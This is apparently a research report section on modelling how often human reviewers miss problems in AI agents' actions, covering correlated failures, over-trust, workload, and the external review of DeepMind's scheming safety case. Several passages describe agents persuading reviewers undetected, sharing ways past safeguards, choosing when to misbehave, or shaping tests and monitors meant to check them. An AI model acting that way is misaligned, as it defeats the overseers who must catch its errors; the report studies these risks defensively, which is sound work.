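Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about methods for making AI systems behave as intended. They start from the premise that every method has failure modes, which they define as conditions in which it has a non-negligible chance of failing. For example, certain prompts still defeat the safeguards of language models despite great efforts to prevent this. They argue that even a mathematical proof of safety would have failure modes, because the proof might use too narrow a definition of safety, or developers might not use the system because it performs worse than its rivals.

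If no method is reliable enough alone, safety has to come from several layers. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they are perfectly correlated. This calculation assumes that one working method is enough for safety and that developers can combine all ten. Dung and Mai concede that some methods may be incompatible because they require different ways of training an AI system.

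Their remaining premise is that existing methods share failure modes. They examine seven methods and seven conditions that could make them fail, such as AI systems that deceive their trainers or sudden jumps in capabilities. Three methods fit easily into current training: feedback from people, feedback from AI systems, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Six of the seven methods can fail if a system generalises from its training in dangerous ways.

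This premise is the hardest to defend. The ratings are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory, and the ratings are not always consistent. In the summary table, iterated amplification is marked as having no problems with deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both.

Methods that share a vulnerability also don't always fail together. Suppose ten methods are all vulnerable to one condition, which arises 20% of the time. When it arises, each method fails half the time, independently of the others. When it doesn't, none of them fails. Each method then fails 10% of the time, but all ten fail together only 0.02% of the time (0.2 × 0.5¹⁰). That is about two million times as often as if their failures were fully independent, but about 500 times less often than if they were perfectly correlated. A table of shared conditions cannot show where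 real methods fall between these extremes.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a method that fails for different reasons to one that fails less often. The example of the invented reviewers supports this. The second reviewer misses 30.2% of all problems, but 51% of those the first reviewer missed. A filter that misses 40% of problems, independently of the first reviewer, is worse than the second reviewer on its own but better as a backup. The first reviewer and the filter together miss 12.1% of problems, while the two reviewers together miss 15.4%.

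### Reviewers who rely on each other

So far, we have assumed that the two reviewers are as careful together as they would be alone, but each may be less careful because the other is there. The first may approve a doubtful action, assuming the second will catch any problem, while the second may assume the first has already checked it properly.

Suppose the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and, half the time, approves the action without reading it. The joint miss rate then rises from 15.4% to 22.8%, halfway to the rate for a single reviewer. The second reviewer now misses about three quarters of the problems that the first one missed. If the first reviewer also relaxes and starts to miss 40% of problems, the two together miss as many problems as the first reviewer originally missed alone.

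The same can happen with an AI assistant. Radpour's researcher misses 20% of hazards working alone. If relying on the assistant raises that to 50%, the product rule gives 50% × 40% = 20%, so the assistant brings no improvement.

According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. This applies even to conscientious reviewers. The paper cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code, yet were more likely to think it was secure.

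### Making checks fail for different reasons

The company can work out which shared condition does the most damage by separating the reviewers one condition at a time. Each reviewer's own miss rate stays at 30.2% throughout:

| What the reviewers no longer share | Both miss |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so all four are shared | 15.4% |
| Workload | 14.9% |
| Evidence | 13.8% |
| Over-trust | 13.7% |
| The cause behind the leak | 12.6% |
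| All four | 9.1% |

Separating the leak helps most, although the leak produces fewer misses than any listed cause. When a shared leak is triggered, it always affects both reviewers, whereas poor evidence on a shared screen may mislead only one. But the company doesn't know what causes the leak, so it can't separate it deliberately. It can only make the two checks as different as possible and hope that the unlisted causes differ too.

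Giving the two reviewers different evidence is a practical place to start. The first could read the agent's own description of an action, while the second sees a list of the files the action would change, taken directly from the operating system. In Yang and Park's preliminary data, dependence was lower when two actions used different parts of the control interface. The second reviewer's evidence should also be adequate. If it always is, the joint miss rate falls to 12.3%, compared with 13.8% if it is only different from the first reviewer's.

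*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends conventional tools that follow fixed rules because, for the faults they cover, they don't share a language model's blind spots. A rule that blocks every command to delete a backup works no matter how convincingly the agent explains the command. But these tools miss dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, and if a rule is wrong, every tool that enforces it will make the same error.

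In blind review, both reviewers record a decision before either sees the other's, so neither verdict can influence the other. The action goes ahead only if both approve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people over-relied on AI advice less often when they had to form a judgement before seeing it. Blind review does not stop the same screen or file name from misleading both reviewers, and the company has to pay for two full reviews of every action. Requiring both approvals also causes more false alarms. If each reviewer independently blocks 2% of sound actions, the pair blocks about 4%.

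Incentives can keep over-trust from affecting both reviewers. If the company rewards both for speed, both have a reason to approve, as staff did in the Robodebt scheme. It could instead judge the second reviewer by the share of planted problems they catch, and have them report to a different manager. Paying the reviewer for each objection would be a mistake, because the easiest way to earn more would be to block sound actions.

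The company can test whether such changes work by showing both reviewers the same planted problems, including those the first reviewer blocks. With the 360 planted problems from the earlier plan, it should expect about 33 joint misses if the reviewers are independent and about 55 if they share all four conditions.

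## When the supervisor's misses depend on the AI system

An AI system and its reviewer can fail on the same tasks, much as two reviewers can, because some tasks are hard for both. The system's reliability, speed and explanations can also change how well the reviewer works. A model that multiplies the AI's error rate by the reviewer's average miss rate ignores both effects, so it can be badly wrong even with a single check.

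### Tasks that are hard for both

In another invented case, 90% of an AI system's tasks are easy and 10% are hard:

| Tasks | Share | AI errs | Reviewer would miss an error | Unstopped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 10% | 0.09% of all tasks |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 60% | 1.20% of all tasks |
| All | 100% | 2.9% | 15% | 1.29% of all tasks |

Multiplying the two averages gives 2.9% × 15% = 0.44%. The true rate of unstopped errors is 1.29%, about three times as high.

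The 15% miss rate is an average over tasks, but 69% of the errors occur in hard tasks. P(miss | problem) is the average over errors, which is 1.29 / 2.9, or 44%. A company that planted errors evenly across its tasks would measure 15%. To measure 44%, it would have to plant errors where the AI tends to make them, or measure the miss rates separately for hard tasks and for the rest, then weight each by that group's share of errors.

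The gap between the two rates is the covariance, across tasks, between the AI's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate. The same kind of term is added to the product rule when two checks are dependent. It is positive when the AI errs most on the tasks where the reviewer misses most. The idea comes from research on independently written programs. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) traces it to a 1985 statistical model by Eckhardt and Lee, which Littlewood and Miller extended in 1989 to programs written by different methods. Their model gives each method a "difficulty function", which *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen program written by that method fails on a given input. If different inputs are difficult for the two methods, the covariance between their difficulty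 functions can be negative. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003), Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi applied the idea of diversity to people working with machines.

A negative covariance would mean fewer errors get past the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer skims easy tasks, missing 16% of the errors in them, and reads hard tasks closely, missing 6%. The average miss rate over tasks is still 15%, but the rate of unstopped errors falls to 0.26%.

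People and AI systems do not always struggle with the same cases. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* used 30 cases. The AI did poorly on seven, and most radiologists were wrong on six, but only one case was in both groups. If the two groups were independent, we would expect an overlap of 1.4 cases, so the result gives no sign of shared difficulty, though 30 cases are too few to rule it out. The radiologists also judged the images themselves, whereas a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may do worse on the cases the AI gets wrong.

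Improving the AI can also raise the reviewer's miss rate. If developers eliminated every error on easy tasks, the AI's error rate would fall from 2.9% to 2.0%, but the reviewer's miss rate would rise from 44% to 60%, because only the hard errors would remain. A company that kept using 44% would predict an unstopped error rate of 0.89% instead of the correct 1.2%. A Bayesian network avoids this mistake if it has a node for difficulty, with one arrow to "AI error" and another to "miss". To use this network, the company needs a way to recognise hard tasks before it knows whether the AI got them wrong.

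### Rare problems

A better AI system also makes problems rarer, and people tend to miss rare things. In visual search experiments, participants look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, that appears in only some images. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which making targets rarer raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40%.

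The meta-analysis combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 40–60% of images contained a target with one in which 1–30% did. When targets were rarer, participants wanted more evidence before reporting one. The standardised difference in the threshold c was 1.80, with a confidence interval from 1.46 to 2.14. Their sensitivity d′ did not change reliably. Professional searchers did not differ significantly from novices. The true effect may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of about 140 eligible results came with enough data to include.

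The invented reviewer from earlier sections has a d′ of 2.6 and a c of 0.77. Suppose a new agent causes a tenth as many problems, and this raises the reviewer's c by 0.5. The miss rate then rises from 30% to 49%, while false alarms fall from 2% to 0.5%. Unstopped problems become about six times rarer, but they would have become ten times rarer if the miss rate had stayed at 30%. The shift of 0.5 is also invented. A modeller cannot use the measured 1.80 directly, because its unit is the spread of thresholds among participants.

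Reviewers of AI agents might also show a weaker effect, because few of them get prompt feedback and the shift was larger in experiments that told participants after every image whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues note that in some classification tasks without feedback, people even shift in the opposite direction and start counting borderline items as members of the rarer category. A reviewer who did the same would object to a growing number of harmless actions as the agent improved.

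Wandering attention could also explain the misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to it, based on tests of 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials. This explanation predicts more false alarms than a moved threshold does. If the reviewer reached a 49% miss rate by approving 27% of actions without looking, false alarms would fall only to 1.5%, compared with 0.5% if the threshold had moved. Shorter shifts might help with wandering attention but would not necessarily lower a threshold.

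*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as hard to reduce and cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. Inserting short blocks with many targets and immediate feedback has worked, and it lowered participants' thresholds in later blocks too. Planted problems might lower a reviewer's threshold in the same way.

### Reliable systems and vigilance

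A reviewer's attention may also depend on how the system has behaved recently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. It draws on Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "irony of automation," which is that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator has had when it fails. This is a position paper, and some of the evidence it cites comes from activities other than oversight, such as writing essays with AI.

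The programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives a more direct indication. Some faults in the code were hidden, and others caused a visible test failure. When a hidden fault came immediately after a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the estimate is rough, but the difference remained significant after adjustment for task difficulty. Over the whole study, participants caught hidden faults about equally often before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). A visible failure may therefore restore vigilance only briefly.

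If that is right, two agents with the same number of hidden faults could produce different miss rates because one of them also makes obvious mistakes. Removing the obvious mistakes would improve the agent but also take away the reviewer's reminders to check. Telling reviewers what they missed might replace those reminders. Participants caught 10 of 36 hidden faults in the first half of the study. In the second half, after seeing how their first solutions had done, they caught 18 of 35, though practice could also explain the gain.

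According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical work on AI oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial verification tasks. Estimates of how quickly vigilance fades over months of ordinary work therefore still rest largely on judgement.

### Volume and persuasion

An attentive reviewer can still read only so much. Suppose the invented reviewer can properly review 40 actions an hour, misses 30.2% of the problems among those, and approves everything else unread. When more than 40 actions arrive,

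P(miss | problem) = 1 − (40 / actions per hour) × 0.698

| Actions per hour | Miss rate | Problems stopped per hour | Problems missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 80 | 65% | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 160 | 83% | 0.28 | 1.32 |

The table assumes that 1% of actions contain a problem. When the number of actions quadruples, the number of missed problems grows elevenfold, because the reviewer cannot stop more problems than before. A company could review just the 40 riskiest actions each hour, but this works only if it can rank actions by risk.

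The amount of review an AI system needs also depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results from READY, a way of measuring how much oversight a system needs, for two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. A team with time to review 300 tasks in every 1,000 could reach that reliability only with the second system.

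A persuasive AI system can mislead even a reviewer who has enough time. The best figures come from Google DeepMind's tests of its own models. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report that in one of these tests, current models swayed human decisions undetected 35–56% of the time. If an agent's explanations reversed the same share of the invented reviewer's objections, the miss rate would rise from 30% to between 55% and 69%. The test did not measure how often objections were reversed, and Barrett and colleagues note that time pressure or weak oversight could also have contributed to the results.

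No fixed miss rate holds if an AI system chooses when to misbehave, because the problems it causes are no longer representative of those used to measure the rate.

### Repeated and simultaneous failures

Modellers often go from one action to many with a standard formula. If each of n actions has a probability p of causing an unstopped error, and the actions are separate chances,

P(at least one unstopped error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

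For 100 tasks, the correct rate of 1.29% from the easy and hard tasks gives a probability of 73%, while the mistaken rate of 0.44% would give 35%.

The formula fails if hard tasks are clustered. Suppose each batch of 100 tasks is either entirely easy or entirely hard. The average number of unstopped errors per batch is still 1.29, but the probability of at least one falls to 19%, because nine batches in ten have almost none and the tenth has about 12. Clustering lowers the risk if a single error is a disaster, but raises it if the company can repair one error at a time and not 12.

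An error in a long task can also cause later errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes repeated exposure, contamination and cascades. Repeated exposure means there are more opportunities for an error. In contamination, the agent keeps and reuses a faulty result, and in a cascade, one error influences several later steps. The formula fits only repeated exposure. Modelling the other two requires a record of which steps relied on which earlier results.

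Copies of one model share weaknesses, so the reviewer's misses can be correlated across copies. Suppose ten copies propose the same dangerous command, and a single objection from the reviewer stops all ten. If the reviewer missed each proposal independently with probability 0.302, all ten would get through about six times in a million (0.302¹⁰). If all ten copies give the same explanation, and it deceives the reviewer either every time or never, all ten would get through about 30% of the time.

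*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates a similar situation with AI reviewers that decide by a two-out-of-three vote. Without a shared fault, the vote failed on 0.4% of unsafe tasks. When all the reviewers received the same faulty observation, it failed on 99.6%. The effect is this large mainly because the simulation's settings made individual reviewers fail more than 90% of the time once the fault was present. But even if such a fault arose in only 1% of cases, it would more than triple the overall failure rate, from 0.4% to about 1.4%.

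Agents that can communicate add another kind of dependence. Suppose 100 agents work at once, and each has a 1% chance of finding a way past a safeguard. If they work separately, one gets through on average. If the first to find a way tells the others, there is a 63% chance that all 100 get through.

### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

The review by Barrett and colleagues brings together several of these dependences. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind published one in 2025, arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One step in the argument is that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight has been enough to stop less skilled employees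 from sabotaging a company.

Barrett and colleagues consider this reliance on human oversight unjustified. The safety case does not specify who reviews the model's work, how fast they can intervene or who can shut the model down. It also assumes that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, although such oversight has failed even when nobody was hiding anything. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers.

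They also find the comparison with employees weak. AI systems work faster, produce more than people can realistically review, and may fail in the same way across many copies. Commercial pressure and growing trust will probably make oversight of AI looser than oversight of staff. If AI systems also write the code for the monitors and logs later used to oversee them, that oversight is no longer an independent safeguard.

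These objections show that the safety case leaves its premise unproven, but not that oversight would fail. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents also don't show how often ordinary controls work. DeepMind had listed some of the weaknesses, and the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it as research. Without evidence about speed, volume and shared failures, a modeller cannot assume that supervisors miss problems in AI output at the same rate as in employees' work.

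### Harm without a discrete failure

A more basic objection is that models built from failures overlook some routes to harm. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three systems-engineering methods to a generic AI company whose staff use a coding agent. In STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), analysts look for gaps in the controls that published safety frameworks describe. In STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), they describe a system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback, then look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances. In FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), they examine how ordinary variations in everyday work could combine to cause harm.

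STPA draws attention to correct decisions that come too late. A safety team may rightly decide to shut down an agent, but only after approval procedures or delayed monitoring have given the agent time to do damage. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast agents act. An agent that acted every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

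With FRAM, they identify four ways in which sound controls could weaken without any of them failing outright:

- Controls drift together. Staff add exceptions to permissions, remove alarms that never find anything, and review more code in the same time. Each change is reasonable, but all of them reduce safety.
- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- The agent's code becomes part of the codebase, which the agent then reads as context for its next task. Its biases gradually enter the tests that should catch them.
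- The reviewer sees the agent's explanation together with its code, so even a careful review is less independent.

The first of these could greatly increase risk. Suppose four independent safeguards each miss 10% of problems, so that one problem in 10,000 gets past all four. If each safeguard's miss rate drifts up to 20%, 16 in 10,000 will. The risk is then 16 times as high, but a model that classifies each safeguard only as "working" or "failed" would show no change, because none has broken down.

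The third pattern is a feedback loop, and a Bayesian network does not allow loops. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns of another loop, in which careless approvals could shape the next AI system because developers train these systems on human feedback. The essay *Engineering a Safer World* applies Nancy Leveson's book of the same name to AI. Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system and rejects the search for a single root cause. The essay adds that an AI system can influence every level of its own oversight, from monitoring to regulation, so loss of control may build up through vicious cycles.

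Carlucci and colleagues criticise fault trees and event trees, which trace accidents to failures of individual parts. Only part of this criticism applies to Bayesian networks, because they can include workload, policies and slow monitoring as ordinary variables. Carlucci and colleagues also argue that probabilities for loss of control would have little basis, since there is no agreed way to divide it into steps and no catastrophic case to learn from.

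Their findings are hypotheses. They worked from public documents, used a language model to suggest possible patterns, and have not confirmed that any of the four patterns occurs in practice. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its controls. Two of the researchers, Fillingham and Walpole, took part in the DeepMind review, so the two papers' criticisms are not fully independent.

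Systems analysis can also give a probability model its structure. *Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2022) examines a nuclear plant's display system, which has two redundant halves. The analysis listed cut sets, which are combinations of failures sufficient to cause the unwanted outcome. One was a single software fault that affected both halves because they lacked diversity. An engineer could enter that fault in a Bayesian network as a common cause.

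### Dynamic Bayesian networks

Modellers can represent feedback with a dynamic Bayesian network, which has a separate copy of each variable for every time step. Over-trust can make the reviewer miss a problem this week, and the resulting damage can reduce over-trust next week. The arrows between variables never form a loop because they never point back in time.

For the invented reviewer, suppose that any week with a visible failure by the agent ends over-trust. After a week without one, a reviewer who does not over-trust the agent starts to do so with probability 10%. Writing f for the probability of a visible failure in a week,

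P(over-trust next week) = (1 − f) × [P(over-trust now) + 0.10 × (1 − P(over-trust now))]

If the agent fails visibly in 9% of weeks, over-trust settles at about 50%, the figure used so far, and the miss rate is 30%. A new version that fails visibly a tenth as often changes both:

| Time since the new version | Over-trust | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 50% | 30% |
| 10 weeks | 78% | 37% |
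| 20 weeks | 87% | 39% |
| Long run | 92% | 40% |

A company that tested its reviewer in the first week would measure 30% and overlook the later rise. The dynamic model predicts that rise, which is a reason to repeat the test after a few months. It can also represent gradual drift if its variables have several levels instead of two. The objection that feedback does not fit a loop-free diagram therefore applies only to networks without time steps.

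The extra probabilities are hard to obtain. If three yes/no conditions can all influence one another from week to week, the model requires 24 transition probabilities, whereas the original network required three numbers for how common the causes are. Estimating the transition probabilities requires measuring the same reviewers repeatedly over months. Carlucci and colleagues note that only the developers have the operational data needed to confirm drift inside AI companies.

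The simplest dynamic models also assume that the rules of change stay the same. Suddenly replacing the AI model violates this assumption unless the network has a variable for the replacement. The length of a time step is also hard to choose, because an agent can act within seconds while trust and company policy change over months. Weekly steps can't represent a loop that completes in an hour, and steps of a few seconds would require millions of copies of each variable to cover a year.

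Adding time steps to the network also doesn't make up for a variable that nobody thought to include. If the agent's code is slowly changing the tests and the network has no node for the tests, the model will keep predicting the old miss rate, no matter how many weeks it covers. A leak probability that varies over time could rise to account for the additional misses, but only after someone had found them.

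## Published models and the assumptions they make

There appears to be no published noisy-OR model of a person supervising an AI system. Frameworks for human oversight, such as the one by Gaube and colleagues, include conditions that could become nodes in a network, such as failure detection and interface design, but do not assign probabilities to them. The closest use of the noisy-OR formula is in IDHEAS-ECA, the tool for nuclear plants described earlier.

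Some published models address related questions. They estimate the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, losses from automated decisions, or error rates for people who run chemical plants and remote-controlled ships. Their results depend heavily on what the modellers count as failure, which events they treat as independent, and whether they allow for unlisted causes.

### What counts as failure and where the person appears

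*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, an essay by Pilditch on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a Bayesian network to forecast an existential catastrophe caused by a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a highly capable AI system whose goals conflict with human interests. Pilditch borrows the structure from legal reasoning about guilt. The AGI needs a motive (misaligned goals), means (enough power) and opportunity (the ability to circumvent human control). Somebody also has to build it, and the outcome depends on whether people have an incentive to deploy it.

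The people in this network are the implementers who put the AGI to use. There is a 40% probability by 2070 that they are blind to the workings of the system they put it into, such as its safeguards. If a viable AGI design exists, blindness raises both the probability that the AGI can circumvent control and the probability that it has misaligned goals from 60% to 80%. There is also a 50% probability that the AGI itself is opaque to the implementers, which affects only the incentive to deploy it. For an AGI that is misaligned and can escape control, the probability of this incentive is 1% if people can see these problems and 80% if they cannot.

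Pilditch's simulation gives a 1.68% probability of a catastrophe by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points. The central estimates alone give about 1.58%, which falls to 1.20% without blindness and to 0.23% without opacity. In this network, people therefore prevent a catastrophe mainly by declining to deploy a dangerous AGI, and much less by controlling it. No node represents a supervisor who watches the AGI at work, so the network cannot be used to estimate the effect of a better screen or a lighter workload.

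Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, start from individual failures of an AI system and calculate the loss that follows:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm | failure, automation level) × average severity of harm

People affect the middle factor. Srivastava and Sah prove that it equals the probability that a failed output takes effect, provided that every failed output that takes effect does harm. If a person reviews each output, this probability is P(miss | problem), and the model matches the formula for harm at the start of this report with its last factor set to 1. A company can observe which outputs take effect more easily than it can trace all their consequences. It also has to record near misses, the failures that somebody caught in time, to know how many failures there were.

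In the paper's model, a single automation level between 0 and 1 represents all human control. The level is the highest of three scores, which rate who decides, how hard it is to override the system, and how slowly people detect a failure. If a person approves each decision, the first score is 0.5, so the overall level must be at least 0.5. Yet the paper assigns levels of 0.3 and 0.1 to two examples in which people approve only some decisions. The scale also doesn't account for over-trust. A reviewer who reads every line and one who approves everything can have the same formal authority and override button.

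Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, models people and AI in process plants. Most of what Wen calls AI is conventional automation, such as control loops, alarms and emergency shutdown systems. Wen's example is a vessel that separates gas from liquid and may explode if the pressure gets too high. An operator can respond to an alarm, and can shut the process down by hand if the automatic safety system also fails. An accident happens if all these protections fail. If the manual shutdown succeeds, Wen counts the event as an incident.

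Models of remote ship operators are closer to human oversight because they mainly predict the operator's error. *Prediction Model of Human Error Probability in Autonomous Cargo Ships* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) divides the handling of an emergency from a shore control centre into perception, decision and execution. These stages roughly match noticing, judging and acting in the sequence that leads to a miss. The model starts from a THERP event tree, which branches into success and error at each step, and adds a Bayesian network for the causes of error.

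*A hybrid human reliability analysis approach* (Sezer, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) uses a network to estimate how likely an operator is to be in each of CREAM's levels of control. *Collision Risk Analysis of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Liu and Che, 2026) includes the operator's mental workload in a fault tree. In both models, the operator controls the ship remotely, so some of the errors are in the operator's own commands and would not count as misses in this report.

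Another kind of model makes the person's accuracy depend on workload. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025), an automated system classifies tasks and refers some of them to a person. As referrals increase, the person finds the two classes harder to tell apart, which signal detection theory describes as a lower d′. Suppose a heavier load lowers the invented reviewer's d′ from 2.6 to 2.0 while false alarms stay at 2%. The miss rate then rises from 30% to 52%. If an automatic check has a d′ of 2.0 regardless of load, the company should stop sending the reviewer more actions once the reviewer's d′ falls to that level.

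*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) treats checking as a choice that can change during a task. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing after reading the code that contained it. The first error was a reason for a supervisor to check more closely only if errors cluster. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions contain a problem overall, but 10% do shortly after a known error. An hour of checking after an error would then find ten times as many problems as an hour at a random time.

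### Where the numbers come from

Most of the probabilities in these models are judgements. Pilditch took two of them, 65% for a viable AGI design and 65% for an affordable one by 2070, from earlier analyses by Carlsmith and Cotra. The figures for blindness and opacity are Pilditch's own. Pilditch specialises in modelling inference, not in AI, and uses what he calls plausible placeholders for values that experts have not yet analysed. In the simulation, the range within two standard deviations of the central value for blindness is about 10% to 70%.

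The forecast also depends on when people build an AGI. The network gives only a 32% probability that this happens by 2070. If it does, the probability of a catastrophe by then is 5.3%, the more useful figure for anyone who expects an AGI much sooner.

Zhang and colleagues turned experts' judgements into probabilities using fuzzy set theory, which lets a vague answer such as "fairly likely" count partly towards several values. Sezer and colleagues combined expert opinions with a method called evidential reasoning and obtained a human reliability of 0.888, or an error probability of 11.2%, which is just above the top of CREAM's range for tactical control. The ferry study in Trondheim instead measured its probabilities in a simulator.

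Srivastava and Sah illustrate their formula with an invented lender that uses AI to process 1,000 credit applications a month. The AI fails on 3% of them, and each failure that takes effect costs $50,000. With high automation, 85% of failures take effect, and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. Human review lowers the share to 15% and the loss to $225,000, which saves $1,050,000 at a cost of $100,000 in extra staff and delay.

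The saving depends on reviewers missing only 15% of failures. If they missed 61%, as participants did with hidden faults in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the review would save much less, $360,000, but would still pay for itself.

The paper's example from real life is Knight Capital, the trading firm whose faulty software release also appears in the review of DeepMind's safety case. Srivastava and Sah put the loss at $440 million. They rate the automation level at about 0.9, estimate the firm's maximum exposure at $500 million, and set up the equation

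$440 million ≈ P(failure) × 0.9 × $500 million

This gives a failure probability of about 0.98 per deployment, which they read as near-certain failure.

The equation cannot support that conclusion. Its left side should be the average loss over many deployments, including those that went well, but $440 million is the loss from one that failed. If one deployment in a thousand failed this way, the right side would be $450,000, and the firm could still have lost $440 million in a single failure. One failure shows that the probability is above zero but gives very little information about its size.

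The other inputs are also wrong. The formula requires a probability of harm, but 0.9 is an automation level. The credit example pairs the same automation level with a probability of 0.85, and entering 0.85 here would make P(failure) about 1.04, which is impossible. The formula also requires an average, but $500 million is a maximum.

Srivastava and Sah then calculate that better oversight would have reduced the expected loss to $74 million and better testing to $45 million. They conclude that the firm should have moved resources from model accuracy to controls on deployment. Their figures do not support this conclusion, since better testing reduces the loss more and both results follow from assumed probabilities.

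The formula also gives no reason to prioritise oversight. Reducing the probability that a failure causes harm by one percentage point saves 0.01 × P(failure) × severity, whatever the starting probability of harm. When that probability is high, preventing failures becomes more valuable. Spending on oversight is better only if a given improvement costs less there than in failure prevention, which may well be true for a company that has neglected oversight.

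### What the models treat as independent

Pilditch's network has five nodes without parents, so it treats them as independent of one another. The essay warns that ignoring a common cause can make a forecast overconfident, and the network includes one, blindness, which has arrows to misaligned goals and to circumvention of control.

Blindness is a common cause of the two effects, but it makes them only slightly dependent because it moves each probability only between 60% and 80%. Given a viable design, each effect has a probability of 68%. If the effects were independent, the probability of both would be 46.2%, and the network gives 47.2%.

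Leaving out a link between blindness and opacity matters more. Pilditch gives similar reasons for both. Growing complexity makes systems harder to understand, while better tools and early warnings make them easier to understand. Implementers who don't understand their own organisation's systems will probably also struggle to understand an AGI. If blindness occurred only together with opacity, the forecast from the central estimates would rise from 1.58% to 1.90%. Linking the two technical conditions has a larger effect. If a viable design and an affordable one always came together, the forecast would be 2.43%.

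Srivastava and Sah assume that the probability of failure is the same at every automation level. This assumption is reasonable if one team builds the AI system and another later decides how much freedom to give it. But Srivastava and Sah point out that a company might test a highly automated system more thoroughly, or that high automation might discourage testing, as may have happened at Knight Capital.

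Either possibility would distort a comparison between companies. In the credit example, high automation leads to 25.5 harmful failures a month and human review to 4.5, a difference of 21. If the highly automated lender tests more and has a failure rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, the difference shrinks to about 8. If it tests less and has a failure rate of 6%, the difference grows to about 47. An analyst who attributed the whole difference to human review would be wrong in both cases.

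The formula also uses the same average severity for every automation level, although Srivastava and Sah list this as an open question. One of their proposed safeguards for Knight Capital was a switch that halts trading within five minutes. If the firm lost money at a steady rate, five minutes would have cost about $49 million instead of $440 million. Their calculation represents the switch as lowering the probability of harm, although it would reduce only the size of the harm.

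Wen first uses layer-of-protection analysis, which multiplies the failure probabilities of successive safeguards and is standard in the process industries. The control system, the automatic safety system and the manual shutdown each fail 1% of the time, and the operator's response to the alarm fails 10% of the time. Multiplying these gives an accident probability of one in ten million.

But the same operator might be responsible for both the alarm and the manual shutdown. An operator who misunderstands the alarm may also see no reason to shut the process down. With THERP's moderate level of dependence, the probability that both human safeguards fail rises from 0.1% to 1.5%, which makes accidents 15 times as likely.

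Wen's Bayesian network gives between 7.6 and 110 accidents per million, at least 76 times as many as the product. The two methods use different inputs, so this gap can't be attributed to dependence. In the network, for example, a sensor alone fails with a probability between 10.5% and 21.5%. Measuring the effect of dependence would require running both methods with the same failure rates.

Bow-tie diagrams raise the same problem. A bow-tie places the feared event, such as losing control of an AI system, in the centre. Threats and preventive barriers are on the left, and consequences and barriers that limit the damage are on the right. In an invented bow-tie, six threats each have a probability of 15%, and each has to get past three barriers that fail half the time. If the barriers are independent and no two threats occur together, the probability of losing control is

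6 × 0.15 × 0.5³ = 11%

If the three barriers against each threat always fail together, perhaps because all three rely on the same supervisors, the result is 45%.

A Monte Carlo simulation of the bow-tie can also make the answer look more certain than it is, because drawing each input independently can produce a narrow range even when the data are poor. Suppose each input has a standard deviation of one fifth of its value. If the draws are independent, high and low errors partly cancel across the six threats, and the result has a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points. If the modeller's errors are the same for all six threats, the standard deviation is about 4.6 points.

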